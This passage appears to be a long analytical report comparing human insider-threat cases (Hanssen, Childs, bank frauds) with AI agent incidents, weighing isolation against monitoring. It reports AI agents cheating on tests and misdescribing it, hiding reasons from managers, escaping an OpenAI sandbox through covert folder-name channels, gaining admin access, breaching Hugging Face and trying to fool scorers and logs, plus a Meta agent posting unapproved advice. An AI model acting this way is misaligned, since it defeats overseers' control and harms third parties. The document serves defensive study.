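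The evidence on concealment is more mixed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in UK AISI's tests and then carried them out anyway. The model did not hide those concerns from anyone who read its reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute later asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. They may have been covering up, or they may have misjudged what the rules allowed. In either case, a reviewer who relies on an agent's own account will miss a lot of cheating.

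### The objection from anthropomorphism

Some critics think words such as "insider" and "goal" are themselves harmful. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues. In NIST's description of cheating, which doesn't refer to motive, developers train models by rewarding results, and a model can learn to use a loophole in a training task if doing so earns the reward. An engineer who accepts that description will look for the loophole, but a manager who thinks the agent is disloyal may replace the model and leave the loophole in place for the next one.

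Martin and Mercer make much the same objection to their own comparison. They note that biologists learned more than a century ago to be wary of ascribing human characteristics to other species. In their view, a misleading answer from a language model doesn't mean it intends to deceive, because the model has no consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They call models "bullshitters rather than outright liars", since a model neither knows nor cares whether what it produces is true.

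One of Martin and Mercer's examples is an experiment in which a model acting as a trader used an insider tip and hid its reason for the trade from its manager. The instructions only suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. Martin and Mercer argue that a model may not conclude, as most people would, that it is best to do what management wants. This explains the trade better than it explains the false account the model gave afterwards, because a trader who saw nothing wrong with using the tip would have had no reason to leave it out.

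Investigators also can't always tell what situation an agent thought it was in, even when they have its records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after an agent in one of UK AISI's tests acted on the real internet, the institute was unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Requiring an answer to that question before responding to an incident might delay the response indefinitely.

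Martin and Mercer think that "the right kind of anthropomorphism" can suggest hypotheses, and a company can test these using the agent's behavior alone. For security purposes, an agent is searching if blocking one route to a result makes it more likely to try another. To detect this, the broker can count rejected requests about the same invoice and suspend the agent after the third. In the example with 20 routes and one gap, this reduces the agent's chance of getting through from 100 to 15 percent.

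The company can also check the result instead of how the agent produced it. If it compares its overdue list with suppliers' own statements, it will notice the unpaid invoice whether the agent changed the payment terms or did something nobody had thought of. Similarly, people who play against a chess program expect it to take an undefended queen without believing that it wants the queen. But the company knows to check the overdue list because it set that target itself. If the agent had acquired a goal in training that nobody knew about, the company wouldn't know which results to check.

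### Observations that would settle the dispute

If misbehavior disappears once the instructions are clear, the agent resembles a program with a poor specification more than a disloyal employee. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hoang told the model that the test would measure its own ability at chess. In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine, a separate program that plays far better than any person, and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and the model didn't use the engine in any of the next five games. Five games are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45 percent, but even that would be a large drop, and what had looked like deceit may have been a loose reading of an ambiguous phrase. The cheating that continued under Kouremetis's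 strictest instructions is harder to explain this way, since those instructions listed what was forbidden.

The more important test for the insider comparison is whether misbehavior carries over to new tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Some agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while others saw an empty record of the team's work. All of them then received a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. The earlier experience clearly affected how they handled the new problem, but they may have carried over an expectation about what passes the check rather than an aim.

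Training can also turn a narrow tendency into a general one. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm then cheated much more on tasks where it did serious harm. This supports testing a model's general conduct before giving it access, as an employer would with a new hire. The result doesn't show that the models are waiting for a chance to do anything in particular.

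An agent that gave up success on its present task to help a later one would come closer to showing a lasting goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes something like this in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, where some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for a shared project. Researchers could test for a lasting goal directly by running the same agent with its memory kept, deleted or swapped with another agent's. If the misbehavior depends on the memory, deleting the memory is an easy remedy. If it continues whatever memory the agent has, the company needs a different model or tighter limits.

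A useful test for concealment compares what an agent reports when it has reason to expect a check with what it reports when it doesn't. If it omits the same facts in both cases, it may just write poor reports, which a better reporting form could fix. If it omits them only when it expects no check, it is adapting to oversight, which would justify unannounced audits like those used on employees.

All these tests leave some doubt about whether somebody designed the situation to bring the behavior out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that could reduce this doubt. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Finding subversion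 in ordinary internal work would strengthen the insider comparison more than another blackmail scenario. A failure to find any would be less informative unless the evaluators could also show that they would have detected it.

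## What records of human insider cases show about each approach

Researchers still argue about whether an AI agent has lasting goals or is hiding anything. There is usually less doubt about human insiders, because a court has heard the evidence. American researchers have collected such cases for decades, and by 2012 the CERT library at Carnegie Mellon held more than 700. The cases show what people have done with access their employers gave them and how the employers found out, but they can't be used to predict how agents will behave.

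### How researchers chose the cases

Most of the figures below come from four studies, including the three described here. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined fraud in financial services, using US Secret Service case files. An earlier report with the same title (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) covered attacks on information-technology and telecommunications companies. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied people who deliberately took documents, data or other property from the US Defense Department.

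| Study | Cases | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, from 2005 on | The victim was an American organization, the offender used information technology, and the records had enough detail. All but one of the insider cases ended in a finding of guilt. |
| Kowalski and colleagues | 52 incidents by 57 insiders, 1996 to 2002 | A current or former employee or contractor deliberately misused access, and the case appeared in public reports or Secret Service files. |
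| Jaros and colleagues | 83 people | Police or federal agents arrested the person after November 19, 1985, and a conviction or guilty plea followed by the end of 2017. All the information was public. |

The fourth study, *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), looked for patterns that saboteurs and spies have in common. It drew partly on files from the Secret Service and CERT project that produced Kowalski's report. In 2005, that project had already reported on 49 incidents in which the insider's main aim was to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person.

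All these rules leave out the insiders nobody caught, and most leave out those whose employers quietly dismissed them. Cummings and colleagues say many offenders escape prosecution because the cases are difficult, the sums are small, the sentences are light, or the employer fears bad publicity. None of the three datasets in the table has a comparison group of innocent employees, so a trait common among the offenders may be just as common among their colleagues. The cases are also old. Kowalski's dataset ends in 2002, when some of the attackers were still dialing in by modem. The percentages therefore describe these offenders and are weak evidence of how often insiders in general do the same things.

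### Fraud with ordinary access

The financial cases are the closest human parallel to the invoice agent. In 52 of the 80 cases, the offender used access that the organization had granted, either at the time or earlier. Only six offenders held technical jobs, and four of them needed no technical method. Cummings and colleagues found that most offenders who used a computer system used it for its intended purpose, such as sending a wire transfer, but fraudulently.

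One offender processed loans at a bank and could edit any loan record. She took out two legitimate loans totaling $39,000, then repeatedly raised the amounts and withdrew the difference. A routine audit caught her because she had removed documents from her own loan file. By then she had stolen about $112,000. This case supports the software approach, because the bank could have stopped her by forbidding employees to edit their own accounts, without anyone having to judge her character.

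Such a rule is harder to write for another offender, an accountant whose supervisor also owned a staffing agency. The accounting firm put her in sole charge of the agency's accounts because of her good work, and she added a fictitious employee to its payroll. She took more than $100,000 over six years. The supervisor discovered the theft only after finding cash missing while preparing to buy a house. Somebody has to be able to add employees to a payroll, so software could have stopped her only by requiring a second person to confirm each addition.

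Limits on single transactions did little to stop employees who stole small amounts over a long time. In frauds that lasted 32 months or longer, offenders stole an average of 58 times, excluding one who stole 756 times. The amounts per month were small, and Cummings and colleagues advise companies to look for places where an employee could stay below the amount that requires a manager's approval. The longer half of the frauds cost an average of about $479,000, compared with $383,000 for the shorter half. A limit on the running total, like the one the company set for the invoice agent's payments, directly addresses repeated small thefts.

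How long a fraud lasted also depended on who could check it. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, and those by other employees 18. Among the other employees, frauds by accountants lasted 41 months and those by customer-service staff ten. There were just six accountants, so the exact figure means little, but Cummings and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that accountants were often "the first and last line of defense" for proper accounting. A company that asks an agent both to prepare payments and to reconcile the accounts would recreate the same weakness.

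Offenders in the defense cases took secrets, which is a different offense, but they also mostly stayed within their authorized limits. In the 23 cases where Jaros and colleagues could compare the offender's security clearance with the material taken, nobody took anything classified above their own clearance. The public records don't show whether the barriers between levels worked or made no difference because these people already had all they wanted.

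The records show how 45 of the insiders got information out. Seventeen hid material in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten used e-mail or fax. Another ten memorized the information and passed it on later, without removing any material.

### Sabotage and access left open

The IT-sector cases support the case for isolation much more strongly. Sixty-three percent of the insiders held technical jobs, and 58 percent used fairly sophisticated methods, such as writing an attack script or creating a secret account to get back in. Nearly half no longer worked for the organization when they attacked it.

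Kowalski and colleagues found that only half of the insiders had authorized access when they attacked. In 23 percent of cases, the insider attacked after leaving, using access the employer had neglected to close. In 29 percent, the employer had closed that access, but the insider found another way in. More than a third of the insiders used a compromised account, usually a colleague's, and in 86 percent of those cases the account had shown no suspicious activity before the attack.

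Leaving one account open could lead to severe damage. A network administrator who had set up his company's e-mail server left for a better-paid job, and company policy let him keep his old mailbox. He used it to crash the server. The company then asked him to help repair it, and while doing so he attached a modem that let him back in later. He read executives' mail, sent employees details of their colleagues' pay and gave competitors information about bids. The company estimated its losses at more than $7 million and went out of business.

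Employees can also keep their old access when they change positions within an organization. A payroll employee at a telecommunications company moved to a position where she no longer needed the payroll accounts, but nobody changed her permissions. She gave an associate the personal details of 1,500 employees, and he used them in more than 100 identity thefts.

Under the software approach's rule of least privilege, an account should have lost those rights on the day the job changed. Under the insider approach, an access review would have found them later. The software approach is better here because it leaves no gap, and a permission that expires automatically doesn't depend on a manager remembering to ask about it.

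These records suggest that the right approach depends on the agent. An agent that processes invoices resembles the accountants, whose harmful acts looked like their normal work. A coding agent with access to a company's servers is more like the system administrators, and far more of what it could do wrong would involve accessing something it doesn't need.

### Warning signs and who noticed them

Insider-threat programs rely on the idea that people give some warning. The records offer fair support for this, with some large qualifications.

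In the IT-sector study, 76 percent of the insiders planned the attack in advance, and 55 percent had already caused concern through behavior such as lateness, arguments or poor work. Employers had reprimanded most of those who caused concern. In 46 percent of cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities. But in about two-thirds of those cases, they included an accomplice who benefited from the attack and so was unlikely to report it. Coworkers knew in about a third of those cases.

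Jaros and colleagues report on 83 people who took defense material. In 32 of the cases, somebody noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Some of these reports may have led to the arrest and others may have had no effect, so the count doesn't measure how well the reporting worked. 65 of the 83 people showed at least one of ten warning behaviors, but that figure overstates what a watchful colleague could have seen. The ten include planning the theft and suffering a setback that contributed to the decision to steal, which investigators may have established only after the arrest.

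The same study shows how a list of warning signs can look better than it is. All 83 offenders had done something listed under mishandling protected information in the official grounds for denying a clearance, because such mishandling is what made them offenders. Jaros and colleagues note that by the time someone meets such a criterion, it is probably too late to intervene.

Vetting fares worse than later monitoring. Only nine of the 83 had sought a particular job in order to take material. In the financial cases, the first known theft came more than five years after hiring, on average. Most of these people apparently had no plan to steal when their employer checked them, so even a perfect background check would have found little. Debt, a standard concern in vetting, was also a poor predictor. Money was the most common motive in the defense cases, but few of the offenders showed signs of financial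 trouble, and Jaros and colleagues attribute the motive to greed.

Band and colleagues found that troubling behavior was often visible before or during both sabotage and espionage, and that organizations often overlooked or failed to detect rule violations. They also called for research into how common the same behavior is among employees who do no harm. Without that base rate, it is impossible to tell how many innocent people a given warning sign would put under suspicion.

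### How employers found out

In the 47 insider cases with usable dates, employers took an average of almost 32 months to detect the financial fraud, then waited nearly five more months before asking law enforcement for help. The true average detection time must be longer if it includes frauds that nobody has ever found.

Cummings and colleagues knew how the fraud was discovered in just over half of their cases. Audits exposed 41 percent of these, while customers' complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical means exposed 39 percent. Fraud-detection software exposed 6 percent. People also missed obvious signals. A temporary bank employee stole 12 bags of cash deposits worth more than $92,000. All 12 customers complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank began to investigate only after the twelfth complaint.

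The 6 percent figure may understate how well software catches insiders, because frauds that software blocks probably never reach the Secret Service's files. Suppose employees attempt 100 frauds. Software blocks 90 before any money leaves, auditors find eight of the other ten, and two go undetected. The Secret Service would probably have files on only the eight that auditors found, so a researcher reading those files would find no fraud caught by software, although software had stopped 90 of the 100. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The same reasoning applies to access controls, because the attempts they block leave no victim and no court case.

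Monitoring records were more useful for identifying the insider than for detecting the incident. In the IT-sector study, people discovered 80 percent of the incidents by manual means alone, and 86 percent were discovered only after a system failed or behaved oddly. But system logs helped identify the insider in 67 percent of cases. In an earlier study of 23 bank incidents from the same series, summarized by Cummings and colleagues, audit logs helped identify the insider in 74 percent. An organization that keeps good logs can expect to learn who was responsible, but shouldn't assume the logs will alert it to the incident.

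### Robert Hanssen

The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs called Hanssen's treason possibly the worst intelligence disaster in American history. He joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. The information he gave Moscow contributed to the execution of at least three people who had secretly helped the United States.

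The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes an insider program that the FBI largely did not put into practice. The FBI's check on Hanssen before it hired him gave no sign that he would become a spy. It reinvestigated him once in 25 years, in 1996, and did not resolve the warning signs it found. It never gave him a polygraph test or asked him for a detailed account of his finances. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and no FBI procedure required him to pass it on.

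The FBI's isolation of sensitive information was just as weak. Early in his career Hanssen spent hours in a file room reading about Soviet spies, though his assignment at the time had nothing to do with them. Later he used the FBI's computerized case system, where headquarters staff could easily override the restrictions on sensitive files. He ran thousands of searches, including for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only if someone had already made an allegation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit of his searches would have identified him as worth investigating.

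Hanssen needed little technical trickery. Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) quotes the commission as finding no sign that he had an administrator's access or had "hacked into any files". The inspector general later described one occasion when he broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors. He grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, pretending that he had been demonstrating a security flaw. The FBI's computer specialists once caught him trying to install a password-cracking program. He told the security manager that he needed it to connect a color printer, and he was not punished.

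Poor isolation also badly hindered the search for Hanssen. In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources in Soviet intelligence. A task force tried to list the FBI employees who had seen the files on those sources, but it couldn't because documents were so loosely controlled, and it investigated none of those employees. The FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen in late 2000 only after receiving information that pointed to him.

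Stricter access controls and regular audits would each have made Robert Hanssen's spying much harder, but either one alone might not have ended it. For much of his career, his job gave him a legitimate reason to read many of the secrets he sold. The remedies also came slowly. According to Fox News' *FBI still vulnerable to moles 6 years after Robert Hanssen arrest*, the inspector general found that the FBI had still not fully adopted measures to track its employees' suspicious behavior.

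### Terry Childs

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how he built a new fiber-optic network for the city and gradually shut his colleagues out of it. From the spring of 2007, he alone had the administrative passwords. He stored the settings of the main devices only in memory that a power cut would erase, and he disabled the features that would have let someone else regain control.

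When managers met Childs on July 9, 2008, to reassign him, he said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that didn't work. He held out for 12 days before giving the right ones to the mayor through his attorney. The network ran without an outage during that time, but nobody could repair or change it. The city had to postpone maintenance on a building's power supply because cutting the power could have wiped the network's settings. It spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 in staff time. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorized user, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

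Childs argued on appeal that the law was meant for hackers and didn't cover an employee with permission to use the system. The California Court of Appeal held that the provision can also apply to people who abuse lawful access. His offense is an unusually clear example of authorized misuse, because a network engineer has to be able to change passwords, decide where to store settings and turn recovery features on or off. Childs had presented some of these steps as security measures, and his supervisor had approved one of them.

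A list of forbidden commands would therefore have been little help. The city needed a rule about the state of the network, requiring that at least two people could administer it at any time and that a working copy of its settings was kept where Childs couldn't alter it. Software can enforce much of that rule. After the city regained control, it gave several engineers access and put a backup on a server they could all reach.

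Monitoring caught the problem, since Childs's supervisor knew for more than a year that the network depended on Childs alone. The supervisor put off confronting him because he needed the project finished and feared that Childs would work less. In February 2008 he finally ordered Childs to hand over the passwords. Childs refused, and stayed in the job for another five months. Vetting had also revealed that Childs had criminal convictions in another state that he had not fully disclosed. A sheriff who found out in 2005 agreed with his own superior that Childs could keep working. The city could not act on what it knew without putting its network at risk.

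An agent that administers a company's systems could create the same dependence by accident, for example by changing a password and losing the new one. The company should keep a recovery credential and a copy of the settings where the agent can't reach them.

### Which measures would have worked

The table applies both approaches to the patterns in these records. Its entries are judgments made in hindsight, and they assume that the organization carries out each measure competently, which many of these organizations did not do.

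| Pattern | Would isolation have prevented it? | Would monitoring or review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one's own loan or account | Yes. Software can recognize the forbidden action. | Yes, but probably after some loss. |
| Making false entries as part of the job, such as adding a fake employee | Only by giving part of the job to someone else. | Yes, if the reviewer has independent evidence, such as proof that the employee exists. |
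| Stealing many small sums below an approval limit | Partly, with a limit on the running total. | Yes, but it often took years. |
| Using access left open after a transfer or dismissal | Yes, if access ends automatically. | Yes, if the review comes before the misuse. |
| Searching for secrets unrelated to one's work | Mostly, if staff can't override the restrictions. | Yes, if somebody reads the logs. |
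| Using a colleague's account | Partly, with stronger login checks. | Seldom in advance, though logs often helped afterwards. |
| Taking sole control of a system | Yes, with a second administrator and a protected backup. | Yes, but managers also have to act. |
| Memorizing or reading out information that the job requires | No. It can only reduce how much each person sees. | Seldom in time. |

The last row comes closest to a case that supports neither approach. A bank branch manager in the fraud study looked up the accounts of 25 people over three months and passed on their details, some of them by telephone from his desk. An accomplice's team used the details to withdraw $228,000. Looking up customers was part of the manager's job, and no software could monitor the calls. Investigators used access logs to identify him, but only after customers had complained.

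Isolation works best in the rows where someone can specify exactly what the insider must not do. In the other rows, it works by taking away part of the insider's job, which hampers the organization every day. Monitoring could have caught almost everything eventually, but nearly every entry in the monitoring column depends on a person reading, believing or acting on evidence. The Hanssen and Childs cases show how easily that person can fail, even when the evidence is good.

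The rows can't be added up to give a score, because they count kinds of misconduct and the studies don't show how common each kind is among insiders who were never caught.

### What carries over to AI agents

The ways insiders misuse the access their jobs give them should carry over well to AI agents, because they depend on what a system allows, not on who uses it. If one account can both create a payee and pay it, an agent with that account can do what the accountant did. A token that still works after a project ends is as dangerous as the payroll employee's old permissions. An agent could also exploit approval limits that ignore the running total, or reviewers who see only the documents it supplies.

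An agent can't carry files out of the building in a gym bag, as a human insider can, and it can't memorize a file for later if the company deletes its notes and stored text after each task. Anything it sends out has to pass through connections that the company can control. Isolation should therefore prevent leaks by agents considerably better than it prevented leaks by the people in the defense cases, although an agent that writes to outsiders can still put a secret in an ordinary message.

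Rates from human insider cases, such as the share of frauds that auditors caught or of saboteurs who gave some warning, should not be used to estimate how often an agent will misbehave or how soon a company will notice. These rates partly reflect which cases reached the Secret Service and had good records.

Insiders' motives are also a poor guide to agents' behavior. In the IT-sector study, 56 percent of the insiders were motivated at least partly by revenge, usually over something that happened at work. An agent can cause harm without any grievance, by following a planted instruction or misreading an invoice.

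Human insiders and AI agents differ most in timing. The people in the fraud study worked for an average of more than five years before they began to steal, whereas a planted instruction can hijack an agent on its first day. In a typical long-running fraud, a person took at least 32 months to commit 58 thefts, but an agent that handles 200 invoices a day could draft 58 false payments in a morning. An annual audit could have stopped many of the human frauds early, but an agent's payments have to be checked each day before they go out.

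## What recorded AI agent incidents show about each approach

Records of AI agent incidents are newer and fewer than those of human insider cases, and most come from the companies involved. The most detailed record describes a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents at Meta and PocketOS, a small software company, caused trouble while doing ordinary work.

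### The shared service in OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a sandbox much like those the software school recommends. Each run had its own container, with no direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. Many agents used the same credential for it.

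The package service had two gaps. It could reach the internet although the agents couldn't, and it let agents read files that other agents had stored there. On May 12, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they had a working message board. The shared credential let them write files, so they could build the board without breaking anything. Later they found flaws in the service that gave them internet access and then administrator privileges.

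In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. On July 8, the agents started another message board by writing messages as folder names. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, found that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Even a strict least-privilege policy would therefore have allowed it. The folder names were a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI could have closed it only by giving each agent a separate copy of the service or by hiding each agent's requests from the others.

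The policy for the invoice agent has a similar weak point because rule 5 sends every connection through the broker. If several agents share a broker that keeps anything they write, one agent can leave text for another to read. A flaw in the broker could also expose the mail server, the accounting system and the bank at once. The company should give each agent its own credential, keep the broker from storing anything another agent can read, and test the broker more thoroughly than the sandbox around the agent.

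Some of OpenAI's isolation measures worked. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out only by going through the package service. At Hugging Face, one agent that had taken over a server could read that server's details, but the system denied its requests for stored secrets and wider listings, though other agents got much further.

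The evidence on logs is mixed. OpenAI reports that no agent altered the logs its graders and monitors used, although some tried. METR also saw no agent change the original transcripts, but in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, agents had made one command look like another, always in small trials. Keeping a log out of an agent's reach protects existing entries, but new entries can still be false if the agent can influence what the system records.

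### The alarms before the break-in

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms well before the agents reached Hugging Face, as the dates in its report show.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time. |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, about scanning of the internal network. |
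| June 27 | Kept working | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service, which failed | After another alert, responders found the administrator access and took the service offline. |
| July 7 | Began new runs | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests with a repaired service. |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect it. |
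| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it. |
| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the runs. |

The June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in, is the most telling entry. The responders had linked the scanning to a particular test, and they knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a path into the network. The run continued even though the responders had evidence that agents had left their assigned task. Network scanning may not have looked alarming in a test of hacking ability.

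The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at that time, or didn't grasp what it meant. One team had seen some of the activity in May, the on-call responders had seen more in June, and another investigation found the administrator access in July. No single alert showed how far the behavior had developed. Insider-threat programs have a central team that combines such reports, and this incident is good evidence for that part of the insider approach.

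OpenAI treated the July 5 discovery mainly as a fault in one piece of software. It reported the flaw to the developer, closed the known routes and restarted the tests on July 7. That would probably have been enough if a program had hit the flaw by accident, but these agents were searching for a way out and found another within about a day.

The delay also affected later models. The agents that started the second message board ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and its internet route were open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels, which probably made the package service a more obvious choice later. Stopping the runs in May or June might therefore have kept the next model from learning to use such channels, as well as protecting the package service.

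On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service. OpenAI could have prevented this by wiping the service between runs, as the invoice agent's host wipes its scratch folder.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion first

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week but did not know whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security records for signals worth attention, and several of them together revealed the attack. Other models then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually take days.

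According to the disclosure, Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to use AI to investigate an agent should check beforehand that the model's safety filters won't block the evidence.

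On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity caused by the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly named its models the next day, five days after the disclosure. OpenAI's monitoring never caught the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face discovered itself, much as bank customers noticed missing deposits before the bank did.

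The July 19 alert came promptly, at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Although that five-and-a-half-hour delay is well under the 15-hour average in the Trellix survey, it was far too long because agents read 956 stored secrets in that time, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI reduced its safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the filters for dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions or the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

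Auto-review uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. It can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI later tested it on a set of runs from the incident, and preliminary results showed that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In another experiment, the product's standing instructions and surrounding software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 percent of their earlier rate.

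These results support checking an agent's actions before they take effect. However, they come from OpenAI, which sells the product, and they cover runs already known to be bad. A company would also need the reviewer's false-alarm rate on harmless work to judge whether it is practical to use. The agents in the incident also never had to get past the reviewer. Many of them spent days looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, so some would probably have looked for ways to fool a reviewer too.

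OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on June 27 staff had two weeks left to act before the break-in. The new response rules may matter more. Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to show it is a false positive, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's deny-by-default principle to the people who respond to alarms.

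### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test, not to damage Hugging Face, and many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks are 22 percent of the total but made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

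This fits the definition of an unintended goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to find and use a given flaw, but they pursued a passing score by other means. Training had encouraged this. In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent had to make a social-media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It received credit for the task, which made the same behavior more likely later.

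The incident also partly resembled prompt injection. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes, because they drew agents away from their own tasks. No outsider wrote those messages, but an agent that drops its assignment after reading another agent's suggestion has much the same weakness as one that follows an instruction in an invoice. A company that runs several agents should treat messages between them like text from outside the company.

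Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the review found Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it connected. These incidents were closer to mistakes than to escapes, because the models were doing roughly what the exercise asked, on targets that turned out to be real.

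Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw after an outside testing company accidentally gave the model internet access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't monitoring such tests in real time. The test environments at Anthropic and Meta lacked basic isolation, so checking that each one was offline would have done more to prevent the incidents than better monitoring.

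### Bad advice at Meta

In the March 2026 incident at Meta, by contrast, a person carried out the harmful step. Accounts disagree about what the agent did. The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, called the agent "rogue" and said it had acted without approval. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) also uses the word "rogue" and leaves out the employee who followed the agent's advice, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent itself exposed the data.

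The more detailed accounts are consistent with each other. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the colleague followed the answer, which gave engineers access to company and user data they weren't supposed to see. The agent was responsible for the unauthorized post and the bad advice, and the colleague was responsible for the change that exposed the data.

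The exposure lasted about two hours, with Privacy Guides reporting almost two and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reporting more than two. Meta's statement that nobody mishandled user data is consistent with the reports of an exposure. Engineers could have opened the data, but The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access. The incident received the second-highest severity rating on Meta's scale, but the agent may be only partly to blame for that rating. According to Privacy Guides, an employee said other security issues had added to the severity.

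This was a mistake. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an outsider influenced the agent or that it had an aim of its own. Meta could have stopped the post by allowing the agent to write drafts but not publish them. The engineer would then have had a chance to spot the error, though a busy engineer might have approved the draft anyway. Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output.

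A sandbox around the agent can't stop a person from following its advice. The most reliable control would have been software that required a second person to approve any change, like the colleague's, that widened access to user data. The agent's wrong answer might then have done no harm. The same rule would protect Meta from bad advice from a human colleague.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

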